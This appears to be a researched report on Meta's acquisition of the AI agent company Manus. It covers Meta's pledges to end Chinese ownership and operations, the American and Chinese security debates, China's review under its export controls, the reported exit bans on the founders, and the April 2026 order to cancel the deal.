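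"Operations" is broader and vaguer. At a minimum it covers offices and employees, most of which Manus had already given up. It would naturally include contractors too, since a company that dismissed its Beijing engineers and rehired them as freelancers would still be operating in Beijing. There is no report that Manus did this, but an outsider could not have ruled it out from the wording alone.

The promise probably didn't cover Chinese suppliers. Manus had adapted some of Alibaba's Qwen models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Once Manus had a copy, it could run the model on servers in any country without dealing with Alibaba again. The Decoder mentions reports that Meta was also using Qwen to develop new models, so Meta is unlikely to have meant that Manus would give up Chinese software.

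Beijing Butterfly Effect could also have stopped all work and dismissed all its staff while remaining on the Chinese register with Xiao as its legal representative. Meta would then have kept its promise about operations, but Xiao would still have had the duties that Chinese law gives a legal representative.

### What Meta did not promise

Meta made promises about who would own Manus and where it would do business from then on, but not about how Manus had been developed, including the code its engineers had written in China.

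Meta also did not explain which company held the intellectual property. An employer usually owns the code its employees write at work, so whichever Chinese company employed the engineers would have first owned the rights to the early software. If that was Beijing Red Butterfly, Meta acquired the rights when it bought the parent company. If it was Beijing Butterfly Effect, that company would have had to assign or license them to the Singapore company, a step that Chinese officials would have reason to examine. Davis Polk lists a partner and an associate who advised Meta on intellectual property, so Meta's lawyers evidently considered the subject, but their findings are private.

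Meta also did not say whether any of Manus's engineers had copied customer data before the purchase, or whether anyone had checked. By December 2025, Manus said it had processed more than 147 trillion tokens and created 80 million virtual computers, many of which would have held customers' files or web pages. Monica, which asked for wide access to what people did in their browsers, had more than ten million users by 2024, according to The Decoder. Manus reportedly stored its data outside China, but a server's location does not determine who can log in to it, and most of the engineers worked in China until the summer of 2025.

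Finally, Meta made no promise about the nationality of the staff. Such a promise would have been odd, since the staff were much of what it was paying for. Wang, welcoming the team, praised its skill with the "capability overhang" of existing models, meaning the things a model can already do but no product yet uses. That skill belonged to the founders and the engineers who had moved from China. Xiao assured customers that joining Meta would not change "how Manus works or how decisions are made". For anyone more worried about the people running Manus than about its shareholders, this meant that the purchase would change rather little.

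### What was new in December

Much of what Meta promised had already happened. The table separates what Manus had completed during its relocation from what depended on the sale.

| Commitment | Already done by mid-2025 | New in December 2025 | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No continuing Chinese ownership interests | Nothing. Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund still held shares, as did the founders | Meta would buy out every shareholder | With difficulty. The Cayman share register is closed to the public. The Chinese company register shows who owns the Beijing companies |
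| An end to services in China | Manus had blocked mainland users and shelved the Alibaba edition | A commitment not to return, and the closure of Monica.cn | Try both services from a mainland connection |
| An end to operations in China | Manus had closed its offices and moved or dismissed nearly all its staff | A commitment to end whatever remained | Look for deregistration of the Beijing companies, job advertisements and occupied offices. Contractors would be hard to detect |

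The ownership commitment was therefore the only large change, and the hardest for the public to verify. Outsiders had to rely on what Meta and the sellers said, and on journalists with sources close to the deal.

### How far Meta carried it out

News reports agree that Meta paid the Chinese investors. Fortune, citing Bloomberg, reported on 28 April 2026 that Tencent and HSG had received their share of the money. The Edge Singapore also lists ZhenFund among the investors paid, and The American Bazaar, citing the Wall Street Journal, lists Benchmark. The reports rely on unnamed sources, but they are consistent, and none of the investors is known to have denied them.

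Nobody has published the amounts, but a rough estimate is possible for Tencent and HSG, which together invested about $10 million at a valuation of roughly $100 million. If that valuation included the new money, they bought 10 per cent of the company. The April 2025 round then sold about 15 per cent to investors ($75 million at $500 million), which would have reduced the earlier stake to 8.5 per cent. At a price of $2 billion to $2.5 billion, that stake would have brought in between $170 million and $210 million, or about 20 times the original investment. Any shares the two firms bought in the April round would increase this figure, while share options for employees would lower it. On this estimate, the Chinese investors had a strong financial reason to cooperate with the pledge.

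It is clearer that Meta paid for Manus than when it paid. Meta spent only $372 million on acquisitions in the first quarter of 2026, so it cannot have paid most of the price then. The accounts are consistent with payment either in the last days of December or in April, shortly before China's order. If Meta paid in April, a large part of the $2,169 million it still owed at the end of March was for Manus.

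Meta therefore kept its promise about ownership for the Cayman parent and everything below it. There is less evidence about the Chinese side of the business. Monica.cn and Beijing Butterfly Effect both still existed in January, but Meta had not missed a deadline, because it had set no date for closing the first or dealing with the second. Public reports don't make clear when or whether it finished doing both.

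Meanwhile, Meta was absorbing Manus quickly. The Edge Singapore reports that Manus's staff moved into Meta's offices in Singapore. Fortune says they joined Meta's AI team, which seems to conflict with The Decoder's report that Xiao, their old chief executive, answered to the chief operating officer. Both could be true if the engineers worked with Wang's group while Xiao reported elsewhere.

On the January call, Zuckerberg told investors that a significant number of businesses already paid for Manus and that Meta would build that kind of tool into its advertising and business-management software. Users could eventually connect Manus to Instagram and to Ads Manager, which companies use to buy ads from Meta. Catenaa reports that these connections still worked after Meta had begun to separate the two companies' data.

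Manus also kept some of the independence that Xiao had promised. In February 2026 it released personal agents that people could use in Telegram, a rival of Meta's WhatsApp, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

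## The security arguments in Washington and Beijing when the deal was announced

American security disputes over Chinese technology companies have usually involved a Chinese buyer or owner. In 2019, CFIUS ordered Beijing Kunlun Tech to sell the dating app Grindr, two years after Kunlun completed the purchase, according to ComplexDiscovery's *China's Meta-Manus Block Adds New Risk Layer to Cross-Border AI Diligence*. With Manus, the buyer was American and the Chinese owners were leaving. This mostly reassured people in Washington, though some doubts remained about the people and code Meta was taking in. The stronger objections came from Beijing.

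### Why CFIUS had little to review

Zhou (2026) explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that a 2018 law extended CFIUS's powers beyond foreign takeovers to some minority stakes in American businesses with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Latham & Watkins' *CFIUS Booklet Key Questions Answered 2025* (2025) notes that the committee can review one foreign company's purchase of another as long as the target has some operations in the United States. Manus had employees in Silicon Valley, so CFIUS could probably have reviewed a bid from a Chinese company such as Alibaba.

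The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) had no foreign buyer to examine, because Meta is an American company. The purchase also reduced foreign influence over whatever American business Manus had, since Tencent and the other Chinese shareholders were selling. CFIUS might have looked into their stakes while they held them, and it could have reviewed a later sale by Meta to Chinese investors. It had no power to decide whether an American company should take on engineers and software from China.

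### The American concerns

The Wire China found in mid-January that few people in American business or government seemed worried about Manus's remaining ties to China. Most of the American case against the deal therefore has to come from older disputes, especially those over Benchmark's investment and TikTok. Meta had its own reason for caution, since three senators were already investigating whether it had provided censorship and surveillance tools to the Chinese Communist Party (Senator Ron Johnson's office, *Sens. Johnson, Blumenthal, Hawley Open Investigation into Meta for Alleged Collaboration*, 2025).

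Benchmark's critics had objected to American money entering a company with Chinese roots. Meta's purchase sent far more American money to Chinese investors, and the pledge made this unavoidable, because Meta could not end Tencent's ownership without paying for its shares. In return, the sellers gave up their claim on the technology and any future profits. This is a better trade for the United States than an investment that helps a Chinese company grow. However, HSG and ZhenFund invest in start-ups, many of them Chinese, and Meta could not control where they put their profits next.

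The pledge dealt most fully with the owners' influence. Shareholders can vote, and large ones often negotiate a board seat or access to internal information. Meta promised to remove every Chinese shareholder, whereas the TikTok settlement of late 2025 left ByteDance with 19.9 per cent, according to the Internet Governance Project. But the TikTok deal also put American users' data, key algorithms and content decisions under a new American-led company, and Meta made no comparable promise about Manus's data. As the new owner, Meta could decide who had access from then on, but the change of ownership could not recover anything employees might already have copied.

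The staff's position was harder to change. Cui Fan, the Beijing professor who advises China's commerce ministry, pointed out in early January that nobody had confirmed that the core team had given up Chinese nationality. In a commentary translated in Geopolitechs' *Expert Close to MOFCOM*, he wrote that they might therefore still be subject to Chinese law as individuals. He thought American regulators might need to investigate further, both for this reason and because the team still directly or indirectly owned two Beijing companies.

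Manus's executives probably also had family in China whom the authorities could pressure, Bishop (2026) wrote in April in *Managing new employment groups; NDRC wants Manus deal unwound; US-China AI discussion*. Closing the Beijing offices left fewer employees within easy reach of Chinese officials, but it did not protect parents or siblings who stayed behind. Meta may have limited what individual engineers could see or change, but it did not promise to do so. American AI companies that employ Chinese citizens already run the same risk, so the risk is a weak argument against this deal in particular.

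Members of Congress usually apply the argument to companies. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, said in a statement about chip exports (House Select Committee on China, 2026) that a Chinese company anywhere in the world is subject to the Communist Party's national security laws. If Meta kept its pledge, Manus would no longer be such a company, but Chinese officials could still put pressure on Meta through its own dependence on China. Bishop estimates that Meta earns well over $10 billion a year from Chinese firms that advertise abroad, at least 80 times Manus's annual revenue at the time of the sale. Meta also relies heavily on Chinese suppliers for its smart glasses.

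The last concern is that someone could have hidden a flaw in Manus's code. Meta planned to put Manus's agents into products that billions of people use, and such a flaw can do more harm in an agent than in a chatbot because an agent can open files and run commands. There is no public evidence of such a flaw. The pledge did not cover existing code, but the purchase gave Meta the right to inspect and rewrite it. Claude, the agent's main model, was American. The adapted Qwen models are harder to check because engineers cannot read a model's weights the way they read ordinary code.

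### The purchase as an American gain

Chris McGuire, who had helped design the American chip controls and outbound investment rules, saw the sale as a success for both. He told The Wire China that Manus showed that some Chinese firms would "choose to defect" because they cared more about making money and working at the cutting edge than about loyalty to the state. He said the United States used restrictions partly to bring China's best people and companies over to its side. Yang (2026) argued similarly on 9 January that the deal showed how the United States could absorb foreign AI talent while tightening its security controls.

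It is less clear that anyone planned this result. The Treasury had given a different reason for the outbound rules, and a host of the Trivium China Podcast doubted that policymakers had meant to make companies leave China. McGuire was closer to the decisions, but he described the policy's purpose after it had produced a result he liked. Cui noted that no American regulator had publicly endorsed the deal.

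The size of the gain is also open to question. Manus already ran mostly on an American model, sold to foreign customers and had its core engineers in Singapore. Meta's purchase brought the team and its product under American control, which matters if the engineers go on to build something important. Bishop's newsletter, Sinocism, later called the deal a hasty and overpriced purchase of a company with "little proprietary technology". If so, Meta gained less than the price suggests, and China lost less too.

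### The Chinese case against the deal

Many investors and entrepreneurs in China applauded the sale. Trivium China's *Will Beijing meddle in the Meta-Manus deal?*, first sent to the consultancy's subscribers on 9 January, reports that they considered it a big success because it rewarded both the founders and their early venture backers. Other commentators accused Manus of running away.

OODAloop's *Inside China’s probe of Meta’s ‘conspiratorial’ $2bn Manus deal* reports that soon after the announcement, China's National Security Commission, led by President Xi Jinping, called the purchase a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out the country's technology base. The account comes from two people who learned of the assessment later, so the exact wording is uncertain. The commerce ministry was much milder in public. On 8 January its spokesman, He Yadong, said it would investigate whether the deal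 complied with Chinese law.

One argument for Chinese intervention was that China was losing technology and the people who knew how to build it. MLex's *Meta's Manus deal highlights China's AI challenge, regulatory gaps* (2026) noted on 6 January that the sale conflicted with China's new Five-Year Plan, which aims for leadership in applied AI. Gary Ng, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *China to probe Meta's acquisition of artificial intelligence startup Manus* (2026) that security had become Chinese policymakers' top concern.

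Marina Yue Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney gave the most detailed version of this argument in mid-January. She wrote that an agent like Manus improves as it learns from its users' behaviour, so the system that gathers and applies this experience is an asset in itself. She also wrote that the basic research behind it took place in China. Her second point is stronger than her first, because Manus's customers were mostly abroad and most of that experience therefore came from outside China. Ji Yichao had also published several of the team's main techniques in 2025, and Chinese competitors were free to use them. China therefore stood to lose the finished code and the engineers' unwritten know-how.

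Some Chinese officials worried about data reaching the United States, the reverse of the American concern. Bloomberg Tax's *China Deepens Review of Meta’s Landmark $2 Billion Manus Buyout* (2026) reported on 23 January that a central issue was whether Chinese technology or user data could have reached an American company. Some people in China had used Manus before the company blocked access there, so it may have held data about them. Monica.cn, the Chinese version of the team's earlier product, is another possible source.

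The example Manus set for other founders may have mattered more to Beijing than anything the company owned. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Wire China that the issue for Chinese officials was "not Meta per se" but the precedent for moving talent and know-how out of the country. eWeek's *Meta’s Manus Deal Tests China’s Rules on ‘Going to Sea’* notes that many Chinese technology firms open headquarters abroad, but most keep substantial operations at home. Manus had left almost completely, and its investors had made a great deal of money. Linghao Bao, an analyst at Trivium China, suggested on the podcast on 22 January that venture capitalists might now tell other start-ups to do the same, and asked what would happen if the next company were DeepSeek.

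Bao also thought that Chinese officials felt outmanoeuvred. The outbound rules had at first looked like a minor nuisance, because American investors supplied only a single-digit percentage of the money in China's private markets, though probably more of the early venture funding. An exodus of AI start-ups would do China much more harm.

### The Chinese case for letting it go

Trivium China argued that Manus probably had no core technology that the Chinese government needed to protect, because it did not train foundation models. One of the Financial Times's sources, cited by eWeek, said much the same. Fu Fangjian, a finance professor quoted in Singapore Management University's *De-Sinicisation and re-globalisation*, noted that leading Chinese developers already give away models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Fu did not think the government was trying to stop AI companies from expanding abroad.

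One weakness in Fu's comparison is that other Chinese firms can also use a model that a Chinese developer releases openly, whereas the sale of Manus gave a team and its private code to one American company. The claim that Manus was only a thin layer also depends on what counts as strategic. The sale gave a government little reason to object if it cared mainly about foundation models, but more if it wanted to lead in applied AI, since Manus had turned other companies' models into a product with $100 million in annual revenue within nine months.

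But the argument about precedent holds even if Manus's technology was worthless to the state, because officials could still want to stop a more important company from following it. Bao answered that they could deter other companies without cancelling the purchase, for example by fining Manus.

He and his colleagues also warned that blocking the deal would do harm. The government was trying to encourage entrepreneurs and revive a struggling venture capital industry, and it had urged Chinese companies to compete abroad. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry at Tufts University, told The Wire China that threatening companies to keep them in line could damage the start-up ecosystem China wanted to build. Founders who feared being trapped might leave before they had anything officials would notice.

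A ban would not remove the commercial reason for leaving either. Xiao Hong had calculated that the overseas market was at least 35 times as attractive as the Chinese one, because customers there were five times as willing to pay and a dollar was worth seven yuan. That figure is correct only if foreigners pay five dollars where Chinese customers pay one yuan. If "five times" already compares the value of the payments, the difference is only fivefold, though that is still a strong incentive. Trivium China concluded that weak demand at home was a more basic cause of the move than American investment rules. Cui agreed that China needed to strengthen its domestic market, but he wanted the government to supervise companies that went abroad.

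### Opposite effects in the two capitals

Manus's departure from China reduced American concerns and increased Chinese ones, often through the same step.

| Step | Effect on American concerns | Likely Chinese objection |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the core engineers to Singapore | Harder for Chinese authorities to reach them | China lost skills that the engineers had developed there |
| Refusing money from local governments | No state shareholder | The company turned down public support and then sold to an American rival |
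| Blocking mainland users | Fewer commercial ties to China | Chinese customers could not use a product that Chinese engineers had built |
| Buying out the Chinese shareholders | No Chinese votes or access to information through shares | No Chinese owner had a say in what happened to the technology |
| Ending the remaining operations | Fewer staff and offices in China | Officials had less to supervise |

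Meta's promise to end Manus's services in China was a selling point for an American audience. But The Wire China wrote that the promise itself was likely to irritate Chinese officials, since the country's market regulator has approved some mergers only on condition that the companies treat Chinese customers fairly.

Zhang said that the relocation drew scrutiny to Manus instead of protecting it. Cui wrote that a company probably could not escape both countries' rules simply by cutting its ties with China quickly. The Internet Governance Project doubted that American regulators would ever fully accept such a company as non-Chinese, but the muted response in Washington suggests that Manus had come close.

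The two governments' demands were at least partly compatible. Manus could have asked for Chinese permission to export its technology, and doing so would not have made it count as more Chinese under the American outbound investment rules. But according to a Reuters report quoted in Sinocism, neither Manus nor Meta sought Chinese approval for the relocation or the sale. An application might have taken months or failed, and Zuckerberg wanted the deal done by the new year.

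Another model was TikTok, whose Chinese owner kept a minority stake, but Meta had ruled that out for Manus by promising that no Chinese ownership would remain. Trivium China still thought in January that the deal was open to negotiation. Bao said that Chinese officials would ideally trade their consent for an American concession, but he doubted that President Trump cared enough about Manus to offer one.

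## January to March 2026: China investigates whether technology was exported

By the time China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) first commented on the sale, Manus had left the country and Meta most likely owned it. Officials who objected had to look at what had happened in China before then. The obvious tool was China's technology export controls, which ban the export of some listed technologies and require a licence for others.

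The Financial Times reported in early January that ministry officials were assessing whether Manus had needed such a licence to move its staff and technology to Singapore and then sell itself to Meta. According to the extract in OODA Loop's *China reviews Meta’s $2bn purchase of AI start-up Manus*, the newspaper's two sources said the review was at an early stage and might not become a formal investigation. But they thought a licence requirement could let the government influence the deal, or even push the parties to abandon it.

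### The ministry's statement

On 8 January a reporter from the South China Morning Post asked the ministry's spokesman, He Yadong, about these reports. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* translates his full answer. The spokesman said that the government supported companies' lawful business and technology cooperation abroad, but reminded them that outbound investment, technology exports, cross-border data transfers and cross-border mergers all had to comply with Chinese law. He said the ministry and other departments would assess whether this purchase complied with the laws on export control, technology import and export, and outbound investment.

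Xinhua's official English report, *China's commerce ministry comments on investigation of Meta's acquisition of Manus* (2026), lists the same three areas. Chambers also lists data transfers and mergers as subjects of the assessment, but the spokesman mentioned them only in his general reminder.

In Chinese law, "export control" mostly covers military goods and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The public argument about Manus has mainly concerned "technology import and export", which has its own list. The outbound investment rules could matter if one of the Beijing companies put money, technology or intellectual property into the Singapore company. Chambers notes that this might have required separate procedures with two government agencies.

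The spokesman did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, or say that Manus had exported a controlled technology or needed a licence. He set no deadline and did not tell Meta to stop absorbing the company. He also did not mention the foreign investment security review, the procedure China used in April to cancel the purchase. Geopolitechs suggested that China might not penalise Manus at all, because the company seemed to have left China completely.

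Merger law was a less promising basis for intervening. You Yunting, a lawyer at Shanghai DeBund Law Offices, argued in Caixin's *Meta’s Manus Deal Faces Scrutiny in China Over Tech Exports, Antitrust Concerns* (2026) that antitrust officials could investigate if Meta gained decisive influence over Manus and this affected China's market for AI services. But Manus sold almost nothing in China, and Meta had promised to keep Manus out of the country. The law firm O’Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta’s Acquisition of Manus* (2026) adds that the antitrust regulator would have needed evidence of harm to competition and would have had to publish its reasons.

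### How the export controls work

China lists the technologies whose export it controls in a government catalogue. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated the version in force when Meta bought Manus as *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). It has 23 entries for technologies that may not be exported and 109 for technologies that need an export licence, ranging from silkworm breeding to satellite encryption. Nothing in the prohibited part resembles an AI agent, so the worst case for Manus was that it had needed a licence and had not obtained one.

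The AI items are in an entry called "information processing technology", which dates from 2008, according to its code. Much of the entry concerns older problems such as compressing and displaying Chinese characters. The ministry added AI items in August 2020, two weeks after President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Many people saw the revision as a way to give China a say in that sale, as eWeek notes. Cui Fan, the professor who later wrote about Manus, told Xinhua at the time that ByteDance might need a licence.

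The current version has four such items:

- speech synthesis for Chinese and for minority languages
- AI interfaces for those languages
- software that grades exam papers in those languages
- personalised recommendation based on data analysis, including software that learns users' preferences and matches them with content

Only the last applies regardless of language. It closely matches TikTok's main feature, which selects the next video based on what a user has already watched.

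The licensing steps are in a separate regulation, the Regulations on the Administration of Technology Import and Export:

1. The exporter applies to the commerce authorities, who review the application together with the science authorities and have 30 working days to decide.
2. If they approve, they issue a letter of intent. Only then may the exporter begin substantive negotiations with the foreign party and sign a contract.
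3. The exporter submits the signed contract. The authorities have another 15 working days to decide on the licence, and the contract takes effect when they issue it.

The two reviews can therefore take nine weeks, not counting the time for negotiations between the first review and the second. Meta and Manus reached their agreement in about 10 days. For a technology that is not in the catalogue, the parties only have to register the contract, and it is valid even if they don't register it.

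The regulation defines an export as moving technology out of China through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation. This includes assigning or licensing a patent, handing over technical secrets, and providing technical services. Transfers between companies with the same owner also count. A Beijing company can export technology by contributing code to a Singapore sister company in return for shares, or by having its engineers write software for that company under a service contract.

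Moving staff is harder to classify. An engineer who flies to Singapore with source code on a laptop takes technical secrets out of the country, but one who brings only experience is not obviously exporting anything the regulation describes. American law also covers showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, a "deemed export", and passing it from one foreign country to another, a "re-export". In the commentary translated in Geopolitechs' *Meta–Manus Deal May Have Violated China's Technology Export Controls*, Cui suggested that China might add both ideas when it next revised the regulation, which implies that the regulation did not yet contain them.

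China has since widened its rules. According to RTHK's *Beijing steps up oversight of exports, overseas deals* (2026), the State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations on 1 June 2026 that require authorisation to export restricted technologies, services or related data. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *When Chinese Tech Leaves China, Beijing Follows* notes that the regulations also cover companies dealing in Chinese-linked personnel and training. They took effect on 1 July, about a year after Manus's engineers had moved.

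### Whether the catalogue covers Manus's software

Zhan Kai, a partner at the law firm Yuanda Partners, made the broadest case that the catalogue could cover Manus's technology. In Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026), Zhan argued that Manus had its own technology in several layers, including request understanding, planning, tool-calling, memory and infrastructure. Zhan said these might match catalogue entries even though Manus had no foundation model. The table compares those layers, and the orchestration of several models, with the closest entries.

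| Part of Manus | What it does | Closest entry | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding requests | Works out what the user wants | AI interfaces for Chinese and minority languages | Poor. The underlying models do most of this work, and the customers were mainly foreign |
| Planning | Divides a task into steps and keeps a to-do file | None | None |
| Tool-calling | Selects an action, such as opening a web page, and carries it out | None | None |
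| Memory | Keeps a record of the work and can retain information for later | Personalised recommendation, which includes learning users' preferences | Partial |
| Orchestration | Assigns parts of a task to different models | Real-time computing that supports recommendation algorithms | Poor. Manus does not mainly recommend content |
| Infrastructure | Runs large numbers of virtual computers | Supercomputer software and parallel processing | Poor. Manus uses many small machines |

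Personalised recommendation is the only serious candidate for a restricted technology that Manus may have exported. Jason Jia, a senior consultant at Zhong Lun Law Firm, told Caixin that Manus used personalised information delivery and preference learning, and that China restricts the export of both. The wording of the restriction partly supports Jia, because it names preference learning as a separate technology and ends its list of examples with "and so on".

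But the item describes a service that selects information to send to people, using systems that it continuously trains on massive amounts of data, whereas Manus carries out tasks that people give it. Its memory, as Ji Yichao described it in 2025, is largely a text record that the model rereads at each step. Marina Yue Zhang argues that agents improve by learning from their users, and Manus would be closer to the item's description if the company had trained its software on users' behaviour. But Ji described engineers improving the agent by changing what the model reads.

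Chambers argues that the AI items are narrow and that nobody can show from public material that they cover Manus. Its examples of narrow items are speech recognition, speech synthesis and AI interfaces, which are all limited to certain languages. It does not discuss the recommendation item, which has no such limit. Its claim about public material is sound because Manus's code is private.

Other entries, read literally, could cover a lot of ordinary AI. The supercomputer entries begin at 97 trillion operations per second, a speed that a single advanced AI chip can now exceed at the low precision used for AI. Another entry restricts technology for translating Chinese into foreign languages if it scores above 4.5 out of 5 on a Chinese industry scale. A good language model might reach that score, yet Alibaba lets people anywhere download its Qwen models, which suggests that officials do not read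 the catalogue so literally, or at least have not enforced it that way.

Kenneth Zhou of the Beijing law firm JunHe said Manus's value lay in its algorithms, system architecture and coordination of several models, all developed largely in China. He said Manus needed approval to the extent that these fell into a restricted category, but did not identify one. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry's academy, said on state television that Manus works like a manager, dividing up a task and assigning the parts to different language models. Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* summarises the interview. The description is fair, but the catalogue has no entry for software that manages language models.

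Manus seems to have the better argument on the text alone. But a company could not safely rely on that, because MOFCOM interprets its own catalogue and would have used an open-ended item in it. An application in early 2025 might have settled the question.

### What left China, and when

Even if the catalogue covered some of the software, investigators would still have to find an export. Cui wrote that what mattered under the existing regulation was which technologies had gone abroad from companies or individuals in China, and when and how, not whether a Singapore or Cayman company passed technology to an American one. The December sale was therefore probably not the export, because Meta bought an offshore group whose main company was already in Singapore. If the code was already there too, handing it to Meta would have been a re-export.

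The export may have happened before any staff relocated. The Wire China notes that since the launch in March 2025, Manus's privacy policy had described the agent as a product of the Singapore company. If the Singapore company owned the early software by then, a Beijing company had presumably transferred it, licensed it or written it as a service. Every update the Beijing engineers sent over would then also have been an export. On this view, the founders' problem with export rules began before the US Treasury asked about Benchmark's investment.

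The second possible date is June or July 2025, when about 40 core engineers moved to Singapore. Their move alone was probably not an export under the rules at the time. But they needed the code to continue their work, and Zhan thought that moving code to Singapore could trigger the controls. If the Singapore company already held that code on foreign servers, the move transferred little beyond the engineers' unwritten knowledge.

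BISI's *The Manus Case and Cross-border Tech Control* instead reports that the team in China shrank from 120 to 40. If those 40 people stayed and kept working for the Singapore company, Manus was still exporting technical services after the summer and still had substantial operations in China when Meta made its pledge. It is less likely that they did, because Caixin reports that Manus treated employees who stayed in China as having resigned, and the Financial Times found the offices empty in August.

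Software that the team wrote in Singapore after the move was not exported from China. Xu Shan, of a state research institute for information technology, said in the state-media commentary translated by Geopolitechs that Manus had increasingly concentrated its algorithm development and model training in Singapore. Xu meant this as a reason for concern, but it also helps Manus, because it means some of what Meta bought had never been in China.

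The exact month does not affect whether the catalogue covered the software. The government revised the catalogue on 15 July 2025, during the relocation, but CSET shows that the changes concerned batteries, metals and building technology and left the AI items as they were.

Jia acknowledged that any of this would have been difficult to prove. Investigators would have had to work out who wrote which code, which company employed them and when the code crossed the border. Much of the evidence was probably in Singapore, where Chinese officials could not simply demand it. The founders could have answered many of these questions.

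### Data about people in China

China regulates the export of data separately. Chambers explains that these rules would apply to Manus only if personal information from China was involved or if the company had transferred "important data", a legal category for data that could affect national security or the economy. A regulation in force since January 2025 also sets duties for companies that merge or restructure while holding important data.

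The requirements for sending personal information abroad depend mainly on how many people it covers. Rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China issued in March 2024 generally let a company send ordinary personal information about fewer than 100,000 people abroad in a year without any prior procedure. The company must use a standard contract or obtain a certificate if the information covers between 100,000 and 1 million people, and must pass a government security assessment if it covers more than 1 million. The limits are much lower for sensitive information such as medical records.

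These rules also exempt personal information that a company collects abroad, processes in China and sends out again, as long as the company adds no personal information or important data from China. Most of Manus's customers were foreign, so this exemption would have covered much of their data even if engineers in Beijing had handled it.

The remaining possibility is a violation involving Chinese users' data. Manus may have had few Chinese users, since access was by invitation at first. Monica.cn is the more likely source of a violation because a Beijing company ran it for the Chinese market. Storing its data in Beijing would not necessarily have avoided the rules, since Chinese regulators also count data stored in China as transferred if someone abroad can read it. The number of Monica.cn users is not public, and it is not known whether the Singapore team had access to their data.

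Zhou thought the deal had probably raised acute concerns about data, because Manus's systems reportedly depended on large amounts of user, operational and training data connected to China. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that Manus sold almost entirely abroad and trained no foundation model. On the public facts, there is less reason for concern about data than about technology. Closing Monica.cn, as Meta promised, would stop it collecting more data but would not recover copies of data that had already left China.

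### Why leaving China was no defence

Meta's pledge concerned what Manus would do after the sale. China requires approval before restricted technology is exported, and an unlicensed export is complete once the technology has left. If a Beijing company sent restricted software to Singapore without approval in the spring of 2025, closing Manus's offices, blocking its Chinese users and buying out Tencent would not have made the transfer lawful.

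The Chinese companies and the people responsible for them would have been liable. Cui wrote that exporting restricted technology without permission could lead to administrative penalties or prosecution for illegal business operations, and that courts can fine a company and punish individuals for the same crime. The regulation allows an administrative fine of one to five times the illegal gains. It is unclear how this would apply to Manus. A company that gives code to its sister company for free has arguably gained nothing, but officials might have tried to count part of the $2 billion sale as illegal gains.

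The investigation could also have delayed the closure that Meta had promised. Cui thought that the two Beijing companies might no longer qualify for simplified deregistration, the quick way to dissolve a Chinese company. Dissolving them during an inquiry could also have looked like an attempt to get rid of evidence. An unnamed lawyer quoted by state television treated the emptying of the Chinese companies as part of the offence, saying that Manus had moved its core business abroad and left only minor operations behind. Ending those operations, as Meta had promised, would have made the case fit this description more closely.

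However, the export controls were also of limited use to officials who wanted the technology back. According to O'Melveny, neither the controls nor the data rules give Chinese regulators the power to reverse a change of ownership. Even if MOFCOM had fined a Beijing company the maximum amount, Meta would still have owned Manus. The threat of prosecution might have pressured the parties into giving up the deal, though, as the Financial Times's sources had suggested in January.

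### The reported travel bans

By March, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), was also involved in the inquiry. It summoned Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, who were both based in Singapore, to a meeting in Beijing that month, the Financial Times reported on 25 March. According to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), officials questioned them about possible violations of the rules on foreign direct investment. This reported shift from technology exports to investment rules may mean that officials were already looking for grounds to cancel the purchase.

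After the meeting, officials reportedly told the two men that they could not leave China during the review but could travel within it, according to Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*. Asia Business Daily's *China Pressures 'Second DeepSeek' Manus After Meta Acquisition* reports that three people told the Financial Times about the meeting, but only two of them told it about the ban. The reports do not mention a restriction on the third co-founder, Zhang Tao.

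According to Chambers, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had only advised the two executives not to leave China for the time being, and had not formally banned them from leaving. Both newspapers may have been describing the same conversation. A formal ban would let border police stop the executives at the airport, but few Chinese citizens under investigation would ignore official advice to stay.

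Chinese officials have not publicly confirmed either version. A foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said on 26 March that he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026). Chambers says that MOFCOM gave a similar answer on 2 April, but the official report of that briefing, Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry comments on Meta's acquisition of Manus* (2026), contains only a general statement that companies must follow Chinese law. The police ministry and Manus did not immediately respond to Reuters. Meta told Reuters that the purchase "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected an appropriate resolution. The public still does not know who gave the founders the instruction, whether it was in writing, or what law it relied on.

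In mid-August the Financial Times reported that China planned to lift the restriction and that Xiao had told employees he would soon return to Singapore, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* (2026). Officials did not confirm this either. The same month, the State Council published rules, in force from 15 September, that let officials stop Chinese citizens from leaving China if they have violated technology export controls or if their departure would affect its industrial or technological security. On 19 August, the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) suggested that Meta's purchase of Manus had prompted the rules.

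## April 2026: China orders the purchase cancelled

On 27 April 2026 the NDRC published a one-sentence notice blocking the purchase, which the export controls could not do. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) gives the English wording: the office that runs China's foreign investment security review had decided "to prohibit foreign investment in the Manus acquisition project" and had ordered the parties to revoke the deal.

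The office did not name Meta, the founders or any of the Butterfly Effect companies. It gave no reasons, cited no particular law and set no public deadline. The rules require it to notify the parties in writing, so Meta and Manus may know more than the public. Neither is known to have published what it received.

According to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), this was the first individual decision the office had published since the current rules took effect in January 2021. The office does not regularly release figures on the deals it reviews, so it may have stopped others without announcing it. O'Melveny says the office had never used these rules to undo a completed purchase.

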